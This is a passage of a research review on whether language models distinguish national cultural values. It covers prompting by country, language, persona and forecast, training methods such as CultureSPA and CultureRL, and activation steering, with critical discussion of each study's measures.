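The WildChat result suggests how models from different developers could end up with the same default. A model trained on another model's replies can pick up that model's tendencies, wherever its own developer is based.

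*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* instead points to the later stage, citing work by Liu in which learning from preferences reduced the variety of a model's answers, while learning from examples preserved it. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since Liu measured how much repeated answers to one question differ, while Bhatia and colleagues measured which side the answers take.

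Post-training pushes different models in different cultural directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined cases in which a person's wishes conflict with a cultural norm. Post-training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to side with the person, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to side with the norm. The effect can also differ between versions of one developer's models. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, post-training rotated the value profiles of two Llama 3.2 models by more than 80 degrees, but those of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models by less than 7 degrees.

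The shift is more uniform on American party politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, from developers in the United Arab Emirates, the United States and China. Post-training moved all three sharply to the left, close to strong Democrats. Party politics is only a rough guide to a model's place on a value map, but the result shows that post-training gave models from three countries a similar outlook.

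The original training text also contributes to the Western lean. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that base models already named the United States more often than any other country.

The effect of written principles is the least certain. Pourdavood's study of Claude could not separate the influence of Claude's constitution from that of its other training. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without the principles, or with principles drafted in different countries, and compare the answers.

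### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model may describe two countries similarly because it never learned how they differ, or because its answers don't reflect what it learned. More training text could help with the first problem, while the second needs better elicitation, the methods used to draw out what a model has learned.

*The Culture Within* looks for this information inside the model. Countries that its three models represented alike tended to have similar survey answers, but geography alone might explain this. To remove its influence, Arif and colleagues:

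1. ranked all 903 pairs of countries by their distance inside the model and by their distance in the survey;
2. predicted both rankings from the distance in kilometres and from whether the two countries share a region and a subregion;
3. correlated the parts of the two rankings that geography had failed to predict.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the survey | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
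| After removing geography | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Most of the correlation remained, so among pairs of countries equally far apart, those with more similar values tend to be closer inside the model. None of the models' results looked like chance when compared with 2,000 random shuffles of the country names.

This doesn't prove that the models represent values as such. They could instead be representing religion or income, because countries that are alike in either also tend to have similar values, and the researchers removed only the effect of geography. The researchers also based the everyday situations in each country's prompts on that country's customs, so two countries could look alike inside the model partly because their prompts covered similar subjects.

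The same study gives stronger evidence that a model can contain knowledge it does not use. The researchers took customs that a model described correctly when given only the country's name, then added a false claim about the custom to the prompt. Llama then gave the right answer only 25.5 percent of the time, and Gemma 17.6 percent. When the researchers blocked the models' internal access to the false claim, the figures rose to 88.9 and 85.7 percent. Blocking it helped much less with customs the models had not described correctly from the country's name alone. The models therefore still contained the correct information but gave more weight to the prompt.

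Naming the United States in a prompt changed the models' internal numbers less than naming any other country, which suggests that the models default to an American setting when no country is named. Countries whose names changed these numbers more also saw a larger increase in correct answers when they were named. The prompts were about customs, such as when to open a gift, which may explain why the default looks American here but closer to Northern Europe in surveys about religion and sexuality.

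Guessing may explain most of another apparent gap between what models know and how they answer. With the country named, the three models picked the right custom from two options 76 to 87 percent of the time but described it correctly in their own words only 58 to 75 percent of the time. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests overstate how well models behave in open-ended answers. But random guesses between two options are right half the time. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 51, 67 and 75 percent of the customs, close to the 58, 63 and 75 percent they described correctly.

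Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* and found a wider gap. They chose 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, and listed who fills each one in ten traditions, from Greek to Finnish. When a prompt contained a figure's name, a simple classifier could identify the tradition from the model's internal numbers 79 percent of the time. The models picked the right name from ten options 67 percent of the time but produced it unaided only 26 percent of the time.

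The researchers conclude that the models hold the information but lose it when they write the answer. However, the first two tests supplied the name, while the third required the model to recall it, and people also recognise far more names than they can recall. The tradition could be identified from the spelling of the names alone 60 percent of the time. When a model got a name wrong under all five wordings of a question, its five answers almost never agreed, which looks more like guessing than suppressed knowledge. One result does resemble overlap. When models chose the wrong name for a Roman figure, they chose the Greek equivalent, such as Zeus for Jupiter, 49 percent of the time.

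Models also seem to have weaker internal knowledge of less familiar cultures. *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) traced how models process questions about a culture. The models first settled on the subject, then on the culture and finally on an answer. For cultures that appear less often in training text, they settled on the culture later and confused it with others more often.

In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto and Kumon (2025) identified small parts of models that are tied to particular cultures but also support knowledge of related ones. This overlap could help a model make reasonable guesses about a country it has read little about, but it could also lead the model to attribute a neighbouring country's values to that country.

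The models tested by Eriksson and colleagues missed the surveyed differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in both English and Arabic. For pairs like this, missing knowledge is the more likely explanation, because if the models knew the differences, we might expect some to appear in their answers in at least one of the two languages. Only a study of the models' internal numbers for this pair could rule out that they have the information but don't use it.

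## Does naming a country or changing the language separate the cultures?

If a model knows more about a country than its answers show, a better prompt might draw that knowledge out. Naming the country usually brings the answers closer to that country's survey results, while switching to the country's language helps much less. Neither method reliably separates similar countries, and some of the differences they create don't exist in the surveys. The most promising method gives the model survey data about the people it has to describe, which supplies missing knowledge rather than drawing out what the model already knows.

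### Jordan and Finland

The best-known test of country prompts used models that have since been replaced. Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models to answer the ten map questions again, this time as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. They then measured how far each answer was from the country's surveyed position.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that improved |
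|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

Naming a country in the prompt cut GPT-4o's average error by about a third, but the error did not fall for 31 of the 107 places. The remaining average error of 1.57 is large, roughly the distance between GPT-4o's default answers and Uruguay's.

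Naming the country in the prompt made GPT-4o more accurate for Jordan but less accurate for Finland. Naming Jordan cut its error from 4.10 units to 0.36. The default answer was only 0.20 units from Finland, but naming Finland increased that distance to 2.43 units. The answer must therefore have moved at least 2.23 units, or 11 times the distance needed to match Finland.

The error also grew by 1.54 units for Taiwan and by similar amounts, 2.03 to 2.23 units, for Finland, Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland. GPT-4o may have treated any mention of a country as a sign that its default answers were wrong, and changed them even where they needed no change. The distances don't show the direction of the change, though, so the model could instead have exaggerated how liberal these countries are.

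How far apart country prompts place two countries depends on the direction in which they move each one from the default. Given their distances from the default, Finland and Jordan must be between 3.9 and 4.3 units apart in the survey. If GPT-4o moved Finland straight towards Jordan, the gap between its answers for the two could be as small as 1.1 units. If it moved Finland the opposite way, the gap could be as large as 7.1. Without a country prompt the gap was zero, because every country received the same default answer. The prompts therefore separated the two countries, but may have done so by far too little or far too much.

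The average error is therefore good evidence that country prompts reduce displacement, but it can't show how they affect compression or overlap. The 2026 models that Daryani and colleagues tested give better evidence on compression, since most of their spread ratios were close to 1 when the prompt named the country.

### Danish, Dutch and Portuguese

Most chatbot users don't state their nationality, but many write in their own language. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether language alone brings out local values in three of Google's Gemma 2 models and three OpenAI models, all now obsolete.

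The researchers asked each model, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to write down the replies. Another model labelled each reply as for or against. They then ranked the topics by the share of replies in favour and correlated this ranking with the one from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. A correlation of 1 would mean the model ranked the topics exactly as the survey respondents did.

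In Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than the Dutch, and in Danish, three of the six matched Americans better than Danes. These should be easy cases, because each language belongs mainly to one country. No model had this American lean in Portuguese. The best correlations were only around 0.4, while the surveyed values of most pairs of countries in the study correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95.

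Models that were more skilled in a language did not reliably match local values better. Among the Gemma models, those with higher language test scores matched local values better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models did worse. Each family had only three models, so these trends are weak evidence either way.

The consistency of a model's answers was a better predictor of how well they matched a country's values than the model's language skill was. When the correlation between a model's repeated answers was 0.1 higher, its match was about 0.06 higher. This is partly a measurement effect, because answers that change at random can't correlate strongly with any country's values. Much of the models' apparent failure to reflect Danish or Dutch values may therefore be noise rather than an American bias.

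### Why a language is a poor stand-in for a nation

Changing the prompt's language can't separate countries that share a language, such as Portugal and Brazil, because they get the same prompt. For the same reason, it couldn't separate Mexico from Argentina in Vicario and colleagues' study. Tao and colleagues add that many people have to write in English for work but would still like to express their own values.

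Translation can also change the question. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) used the World Values Survey's official translations and found that some were not equivalent. The English questionnaire asks about "having casual sex", while the German version describes sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one describes sex outside marriage. A model could give different answers in German and Arabic just because the questions differ. Survey respondents could too, so some of the differences between countries on this question may come from its wording.

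### Language and country compared

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté made the most thorough comparison of the two methods. They gave ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey. The models came from American, European and Chinese companies and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, all since replaced. The study covered 11 countries, each paired with one language, and collected 332,640 answers. Native speakers checked the translations.

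Some prompts used the local language and asked only for the perspective of "a human". Others named a nationality, asking for the perspective of a Turkish person, for example, in either Turkish or English. For each question or Hofstede dimension, the researchers correlated the models' answers for the 11 countries with the survey results.

| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
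| Local language only | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language and country | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English and country | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Naming the country worked better than using its language, and naming it in English worked best. Adding the local language to a prompt that named the country made the differences between countries less accurate.

Changing the language made the models' answers differ, but often in ways unrelated to real differences. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté measured spread as the standard deviation across countries divided by the average answer. When asked how important it is to know about science in daily life, the models had a spread of 0.42 across languages, compared with 0.22 among people surveyed. The models' differences on that question had a correlation of −0.10 with the surveyed ones, so the extra separation didn't match the real differences and, if anything, ran slightly against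 them. Eriksson and colleagues similarly found that using local languages widened the differences between societies in the models' answers about everyday norms without making those differences much more accurate.

On the most divisive questions, the models' answers still varied less than people's. The spread on homosexuality was 0.59 among people, 0.10 in the models when only the language changed, and 0.29 with a country prompt in English. On abortion, the figures were 0.45, 0.07 and 0.18. On both questions, naming the country produced more than twice the spread that changing only the language did. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap between models and people, because dividing by the average lowers the result for a model that gives high ratings everywhere.

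### One prompt that suits six countries

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also compared the models' full set of answers to 23 World Values Survey questions with each country's answers. When the prompt was in English and named a country, the models' answers correlated well with those from the Netherlands (0.92), the United States (0.87), Germany (0.85) and Japan (0.74). But when the models were told to answer as an Indian, their answers correlated at only 0.20 with Indians' answers and at 0.72 with Americans'.

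Their full results show that the models matched people from six of the 11 countries better when told to answer as an Arab than when told to answer as someone from that country.

| People surveyed | Match when the prompt names their own country | Match when the prompt asks for an Arab perspective |
|---|---|---|
| India | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Turkey | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Iran | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Russia | 0.46 | 0.53 |
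| Brazil | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| China | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The most likely explanation is that the models moved too little from their default for most countries and furthest for the Arab prompt. If the other countries also differ from the default mainly by being more traditional, a large step in that direction would fit Turkey or India better than the small step the models took when told to be Turkish or Indian. In that case, the models were partly placing countries along a single line from Western to traditional, which would reduce displacement but leave quite different cultures overlapping. The gaps for China, Brazil and Russia are small enough to be chance, but those for India, Turkey and Iran are larger.

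Some of the models' replies were caricatures. Asked to answer as a Dutch person, Gemini described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade". A model that relies on stereotypes will do best on countries and topics that have strong ones, and these may be wrong or out of date.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, also found that naming a country in an English prompt brought answers closer to that country's scores than changing the language did. They gave Hofstede's questionnaire to six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and measured the distance from the official scores for China and the United States. Averaged over models and dimensions, the distance from China was 37 points out of 100 when the prompt was in English and named no country. It fell to 32 when the prompt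 was in Chinese, to 29 when the prompt was in Chinese and named China, and to 26 when the prompt was in English and named China.

For the United States, the distance was already 18 points in English, and naming the country raised it to 19, a much smaller increase than Finland's. Neither GPT-5 nor the two DeepSeek models came within 20 points of China under any prompt, even though DeepSeek is a Chinese company.

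These distances are uncertain because Hofstede's formulas include constants that he did not publish for the national scores. For this reason, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté did not compare absolute scores. Luther and Brown chose constants that centred the models' results on the scale, but other constants could change how close each model appears to be to either country. Their study also covers only two countries, so it can't show whether China became easier to distinguish from, say, Japan.

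### Playing a role or making a forecast

Telling a model to be Egyptian is a different request from asking it what an Egyptian would say. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared the two in four recent models. They used 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 countries, and tested four kinds of prompt in the survey's own languages:

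- the question alone;
- the question after "I am from Egypt";
- an instruction to answer as if from Egypt;
- a request to predict how someone from Egypt would answer.

For each question, they measured the gap between the model's default English answer and the answers of people in the country, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then repeated the measurement with the new prompt. The table shows the average reduction in the gap, so a negative number means the prompt widened it.

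| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, for which it was no better than role-play. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, it beat role-play in all 13 countries, though Gemini's result covers fewer questions because the model gave no usable answer for about a fifth of the forecasts. Forecasting's advantage may help explain why Daryani and colleagues, who asked models to estimate a population's answers, found such small errors. Changing only the language altered the answers but did almost nothing to help.

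Even the best result was modest, with GPT-5.4's average gap falling by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. But the gap could not reach zero, because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with a population's varied answers. If 60 percent of Kenyans answer yes to a question, a model that answers yes is still 0.40 away from them. The avoidable part of the gap therefore probably fell by more than a fifth.

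### Large contrasts and small ones

The models' forecasts were most useful for countries that differ sharply from the English-speaking world. Three of the four models had their largest gain for Jordan, and gains were also large for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. The gains were much smaller for Britain, Canada and the United States. For GPT-5.4 they were 0.010, 0.018 and 0.025.

Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large contrasts between countries more easily than fine distinctions among similar ones. This is plausible, but the study's design would produce some of this pattern anyway. The default answers already resemble those of Britain and the United States, so there is less to improve. A single answer also can't express a small difference between two countries. The Canadians in the study all took the survey in French, so this is not purely a comparison of English-speaking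 countries.

Qwen's forecasts for all three countries were worse than its default answers, and neither point explains why. About 40 percent of its answers moved further from the surveyed ones, and only about a quarter moved closer. Qwen changed answers that it should have kept, as GPT-4o did for Finland.

Success also depended on the topic. All four models improved most on religion, where GPT-5.4 put the Arabic-speaking countries well above the world average and China, Canada and Britain well below it, as the survey does. On trust in institutions, it placed India much too high and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. A forecast that separates two countries correctly on religion but wrongly on trust would look more accurate than it is on a value map, which gives religion heavy weight and leaves out confidence in institutions.

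### Names and jobs as hints

A user's name may also suggest a country. Rajesh's Princeton thesis, *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), placed eight models on the Inglehart–Welzel map and compared them with eight countries. Names shifted the answers, but less reliably than country prompts, and the two effects were unrelated. For a chatbot that gives advice, a weak response to names may be good, since a name is weak evidence of what a person believes. In Pourdavood's test, Claude barely changed its advice even when users said where they lived.

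The thesis also measures distance and direction separately, whereas most studies treat them as one measure. Country prompts often brought a model closer to the right country, but the model did not always move in the right direction. Suppose a country lies 4 units to the left of a model's default position on the map, at the same height. If the prompt moves the model 2 units left and 2 units up, the distance falls from 4 to 2.8. By distance alone the prompt worked, but it also made the country look much more secular than it is, which could put the country in a different cultural zone.

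A person's job is a still weaker hint of nationality. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) had five open models answer the map questions as people in 234 occupations, from dancer to actuary. The answers mostly stayed in or near the Western part of the map. Within that part, answers for jobs in design and social services were closest to Protestant Europe, while those for accounting, insurance and cybersecurity moved up towards the Confucian zone. Assigning a model a role therefore does not by itself change its cultural default, and the model seems to answer as a Western member of the occupation unless told otherwise.

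### Describing values instead of nationalities

Models can give answers from almost any part of the map if the prompt describes a person's values. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, listed ten characteristics, such as religiosity, national pride, trust and happiness, and created a fictional person for every combination of them, 93,312 in all. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrote a short biography of each person, and a model then answered the map questions as that person.

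Without a persona, the model's answers placed it in the secular, self-expression quarter of the map. With the personas, its answers covered a much wider area than real countries do. Some of this spread is expected, because individuals vary more than national averages, the set included combinations that few real people have, and a persona described as very happy nearly determines the answer to the question on happiness. But the result does show that a model can express values outside its Western default.

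The model does not reliably link values to places. When Greco and colleagues let it assign a home country to each fictional person, most were placed in North America and Europe, with the United States the most common country, even though the fictional people covered every combination of values equally.

### Personas from real survey answers

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, by Abels and colleagues, takes that link from the survey instead of from the model. To predict how Ghanaians would answer a new question, the method works as follows:

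1. Pick real Ghanaian respondents from the World Values Survey.
2. Turn each one's answers to the map questions into short written descriptions of their values.
3. Give the model one person's descriptions and record the probability it assigns to each answer to the new question.
4. Average these probabilities over all the people picked.

The researchers tested this on the United Kingdom and nine places at the outer edges of the value map, such as Sweden, Japan, Ghana and Jordan. They compared it with three other kinds of prompt: one that asked for a typical human's answer, one that named the country, and one that described people by traits such as age and education. The models included versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

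The other prompts did fairly well for the United Kingdom and much worse for countries that appear less often in training data. Value personas had smaller errors for most combinations of model and country. The improvement was largest for countries like Ghana, which narrowed the accuracy gap between well-represented and poorly represented countries. Much of the gain came from the first few personas, so the method need not use many.

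Adding the person's nationality made little difference when the persona already described their values, but it helped a great deal when the persona contained only traits such as age and education. The descriptions of values seem to supply most of what a model would otherwise have to infer from the country's name.

These results are good evidence of less displacement on the questions tested. Abels and colleagues did not measure the distances between countries, so any effect on compression or overlap is an inference. The inference is reasonable, because if errors shrink most for the countries furthest from the default, the countries should end up further apart, and in the right direction. But the nine outlying places were already far apart. Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which the models in the everyday-norms study did not distinguish, would be a harder test.

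### Adding variety without moving the average

Even with value personas, the simulated answers varied too little within each country. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more likely. On a rating scale, this also pulls the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction:

- new probability of an answer ∝ (old probability)^(1/*T*) × *e*^(*β* × the answer's value)

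Here *T* is the temperature, and a value above 1 spreads the answers out. The second part tilts the whole distribution up or down the scale, with *β* chosen to restore the original average. The researchers choose *T* for each question by finding the value that works best on all the other questions, so they never fit it to the answers being predicted.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities on a five-point scale, and *T* is 2:

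| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 1% | 4% | 15% | 70% | 10% | 3.84 | 0.69 |
| Higher temperature only | 5% | 11% | 21% | 45% | 17% | 3.58 | 1.06 |
| With the correction | 3% | 7% | 18% | 49% | 24% | 3.84 | 0.96 |

Raising the temperature lowers the average by about a quarter of a point. The correction (a *β* of about 0.25) restores the average while keeping most of the added variety. In the study, the calibrated answers varied about as much as real people's answers.

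The correction leaves every national average unchanged, so it can't change the distance between two countries on a map of averages. It only makes the simulated people within each country less uniform. All the improvement in the countries' positions comes from the personas.

The personas also change what the test measures. A model given a Ghanaian's survey answers only has to predict how someone with those values would answer another question, which doesn't require knowledge of how Ghana differs from Sweden. The study compares its method only with other prompts, so it's unclear how much the language model adds to what ordinary statistics could predict from the same answers. The method also needs individual survey data, and for countries such as Egypt, Kuwait and Qatar, the survey lacks answers to some of the questions used to build the personas.

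## Can training or steering make a model tell cultures apart?

Training can bring a model's answers closer to survey results, and steering can change their position on the value map. There is little evidence that either helps a model tell similar countries apart, because most researchers measured only how well the answers fit each country. That fit can improve even if the model's answers for different countries overlap as much as before. There is also a dispute about whether a model should match national averages at all.

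### Training a model on its own changed answers

Value personas work by giving the model survey answers from real people. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to do without such data. Their method, CultureSPA, assumes that a model already knows something about other cultures and trains it to use that knowledge:

1. Llama 3 8B wrote about 13,000 multiple-choice questions, with 260 World Values Survey questions as examples.
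2. It answered each question with no country named, then again as a person from each of 18 countries.
3. The researchers kept the 62,127 cases, about 27 percent, in which naming the country changed the answer.
4. They trained the model to give the changed answer whenever the prompt named that country.

They scored the result from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the model always picks the country's most common survey answer.

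| Llama 3 8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| No country named | 62.29 |
| Country named | 66.22 |
| Country named, with an instruction to compare it with other cultures | 67.50 |
| CultureSPA, country named | 67.29 |
| CultureSPA trained on answers given under the comparison instruction, country named | 68.01 |

Naming the country closed about 10 percent of the gap to a perfect score, and the best of these trained versions closed 5 percent of the remaining gap. The comparison instruction achieved most of that further gain without any training. Training raised Nigeria's score the most, from 60.5 to 65.4, but did not raise Germany's or Australia's.

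When Xu and colleagues trained the model on answers that had not changed, it matched Canada, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands better but Asian and African countries worse. The unchanged answers probably reflected the model's Western default. This fits the evidence that models contain cultural knowledge they don't always use. But the method can't teach a model differences it never learned, and it doesn't check whether a changed answer is accurate or a stereotype.

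Xu and colleagues also tested how well the model tells countries apart, which few others have done. They measured how similar each pair of countries was in the model's answers and in the survey, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlation was 0.87 with a country prompt alone and 0.92 after training. It rose to 0.96 when the trained model's prompt also included five real survey answers from the country, but they don't report a figure for that prompt without training.

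These correlations are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that a model can tell similar countries apart. In the survey, the 18 countries fall into two groups, one with the countries of North America, Western Europe and Oceania and the other with the rest. A model that only sorted countries into these two groups would score well, even if it gave Kenya and Nigeria the same answers.

### Rewarding answers that fit survey norms

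In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) took their norms from the World Values Survey instead of from the model. They selected 62 questions whose most common answer differs between countries and grouped them into eight clusters, such as religion, gender roles and work. They then turned each country's most common answers into statements. One of the statements for Turkey is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time.

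They used these statements to train Qwen 2.5 3B, a small Chinese model, by reinforcement learning:

1. Find the cluster closest in meaning to a training question, and drop the question if none is close.
2. Have the model write several answers.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini compare each answer with the country's statements in that cluster. An answer earns 1 point if it supports at least one statement, loses 1 if it contradicts any, and gets 0 if it does neither.
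4. Make the model more likely to give the answers that scored above the average for that question.

GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human labels on 81 percent of 101 answers, all of them judged against Chinese norms.

The table compares CultureRL with the untrained model and with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Each figure is an average over the nine countries in the study, and the trained models were trained on all nine at once.

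| | World Values Survey match | Distance from Hofstede's scores (lower is better) | Content moderation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 79.5 | 135 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL | 82.8 | 118 | 48.2 |

CultureRL did best on all three tests, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about two-thirds of its gain on the World Values Survey. That test is also the least independent of the training, because the rewards came from the same survey. The content moderation test, in which the model has to recognise hate speech and similar material in each country's language, differs more from the training.

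A better survey match doesn't show that a model's answers for different countries became more distinct. Suppose 70 percent of people in one country answer yes to a question and 30 percent do in another. One model says yes half the time for both countries. A second model always says yes for the first country and no for the second. The study's measure, which compares distributions of answers, gives the first model 0.97 and the second 0.83, even though only the second model tells the countries apart.

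Zhao and colleagues also tested free-text replies to 100 questions from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with models. GPT-4o compared the replies in pairs and rated CultureRL's above the fine-tuned model's for most countries. But GPT-4o's prompt included the survey statements, so the comparison measured how well a reply expressed the majority view, not how useful it was.

### Better for Americans, worse for the Chinese

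Improving the fit for one country can worsen it for another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (September 2026) divided survey respondents in China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They asked three models, 100 times for each group, how important God is in life on a scale from 1 to 10. They measured error as the average distance a model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's, divided by 9, the largest possible distance.

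Bielik, a Polish model, made its worst errors on five groups, all of them American. The researchers trained it on 1,180 examples, pairing each of these groups with its most common answers to 236 other survey questions. They left out every question on religion so that the model could not memorise the right answers about God. The averages below come from the study's published figures.

| Groups | Error before | Error after | Groups that improved |
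|---|---|---|---|
| Five American groups used in training | 0.342 | 0.284 | 5 of 5 |
| Other American groups | 0.266 | 0.274 | 6 of 12 |
| Slovak groups | 0.249 | 0.217 | 20 of 23 |
| Chinese groups | 0.173 | 0.250 | 3 of 23 |
| All 63 groups | 0.232 | 0.245 | 34 of 63 |

After training, the error fell by 16.8 percent for the five American groups but rose by an average of 50.2 percent for the Chinese ones. The five groups with the largest errors were then all older Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele explain that training pushed the answers up the scale for everyone. This reduced the error for Slovaks, whose average of 6.4 is close to the American 6.7, and increased it for the Chinese, whose average is 2.8. A shift shared by all countries doesn't make them easier to tell apart.

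The same method failed for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. The five groups with the largest error were all Chinese. After the model was trained on their answers, its error grew for four of them and for 16 of the 18 other Chinese groups. The researchers suggest that Qwen may be too small to learn from such training, or that its earlier post-training made it harder to change.

A simpler possibility is that the models learned to choose higher numbers rather than anything about either country's values. One model learned from Americans and the other from Chinese people, yet both ended up giving higher numbers. Qwen's answers for the older Chinese men in its training groups also moved up the scale, away from the surveyed answers. With only one test question, the study can't rule out this explanation.

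### Adding a direction to the model's internal state

Activation steering changes a model's answers without retraining it, by adding a vector to the lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text. In *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Dang and Masud (2026) used it on three small models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B.

They first had another model turn the ten map questions into 600 dilemmas about family, work and law. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones. Half the dilemmas served to find the directions and half to test them. For the survival to self-expression axis, the method works like this:

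1. Give the model a dilemma followed by the self-expression option, and record its internal numbers.
2. Do the same with the survival option.
3. Subtract the second set of numbers from the first, and average the differences over many dilemmas. The result is the direction.
4. Add the direction to the model's internal numbers while it answers new dilemmas:

- new state = old state + strength × direction

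The researchers did this in the four layers where it had the most effect. A strength of 0.2 clearly moved Qwen and Gemma without making their text less fluent. Llama needed 0.4, which reduced its fluency somewhat.

Pushing a model along one axis also moved it along the other. Dang and Masud measure this with an entanglement ratio:

- entanglement ratio = size of the shift on the other axis ÷ size of the shift on the intended axis

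A ratio of 0 would mean the axes move independently. The ratios were between 0.7 and 0.9, so a one-unit push along one axis came with a shift of 0.7 to 0.9 units along the other.

This is a problem because many countries don't lie along that diagonal. China and Russia, for example, combine secular values with survival values. A second push could in principle cancel the unwanted shift, but it would have to be strong, and strong pushes damage fluency. If each unit of push along one axis also shifts the other by 0.8 units, and the effects simply add up, moving one unit along a single axis takes a push of 2.8 units along that axis and an opposing push of 2.2 units along the other. At 0.9, the pushes rise to 5.3 and 4.7 units.

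Dang and Masud think the models learned this link from people, since they found a correlation of 0.474 between the axes in survey data. If both axes have the same spread, this means that a country one unit further towards self-expression is on average 0.47 units more secular. The link is stronger in the models, so they seem to exaggerate a real pattern.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the model moved in the right direction. By the paper's definition, adding the self-expression direction should raise a model's self-expression score, but Llama's fell by 0.17 to 0.26 across the three settings. Qwen's rose by 0.15 in work dilemmas and fell by 0.22 in legal ones, and its average change was almost zero. Such inconsistent results make it hard to place a model at a chosen point on the map.

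Even precise steering would not supply knowledge about countries. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, an extended version of the study, reports that its steering directions contain no information about any country. To get answers typical of India or Denmark, a user has to know where that country belongs on the map and choose the direction and strength of steering to match.

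*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) instead calculated a separate direction for each country to compare with its own method. It suggests that one fixed direction is a poor match for a target with six attributes, but notes that a more thorough search might find better ones.

Shen, Cai and colleagues made the most direct attempt to keep cultures apart inside a model in *CALM*. During training, they pulled together the model's internal representations of texts from the same culture and pushed apart those of texts from different cultures. The training sets no target distance between cultures, so it does not specifically push Sweden closer to Norway than to Egypt. They tested the model on cultural facts, values, hate speech and social bias, but not on national value profiles.

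### Adding demographic detail to the country

Many people differ from their country's average, so a fuller description of a person should allow better predictions. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) described World Values Survey respondents by 11 characteristics, including age, income, occupation, education and religion. They present this as a shift away from national labels, but country is still one of the 11 characteristics.

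The training data covers ten countries and 16 questions. When respondents with the same profile answered a question differently, the researchers discarded that question for that profile. The remaining 56,152 examples are meant to show a consensus among similar people, but only about a third of the original samples had a profile that anyone else shared, and each of the others reflects just one person's answer.

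The researchers then trained four Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning. For each profile and question, the model described how the person's characteristics might relate to the question, compared the options and chose one. It received a reward only if its choice exactly matched the survey answer.

On profiles left out of training, the largest trained model, Qwen3 8B, was right 48.6 percent of the time. GPT-4o, an older and larger model, scored 48.5 percent, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45.1 percent. With 6,240 test cases, chance could easily produce the difference between Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o. Training raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 44.3 to 47.9 percent.

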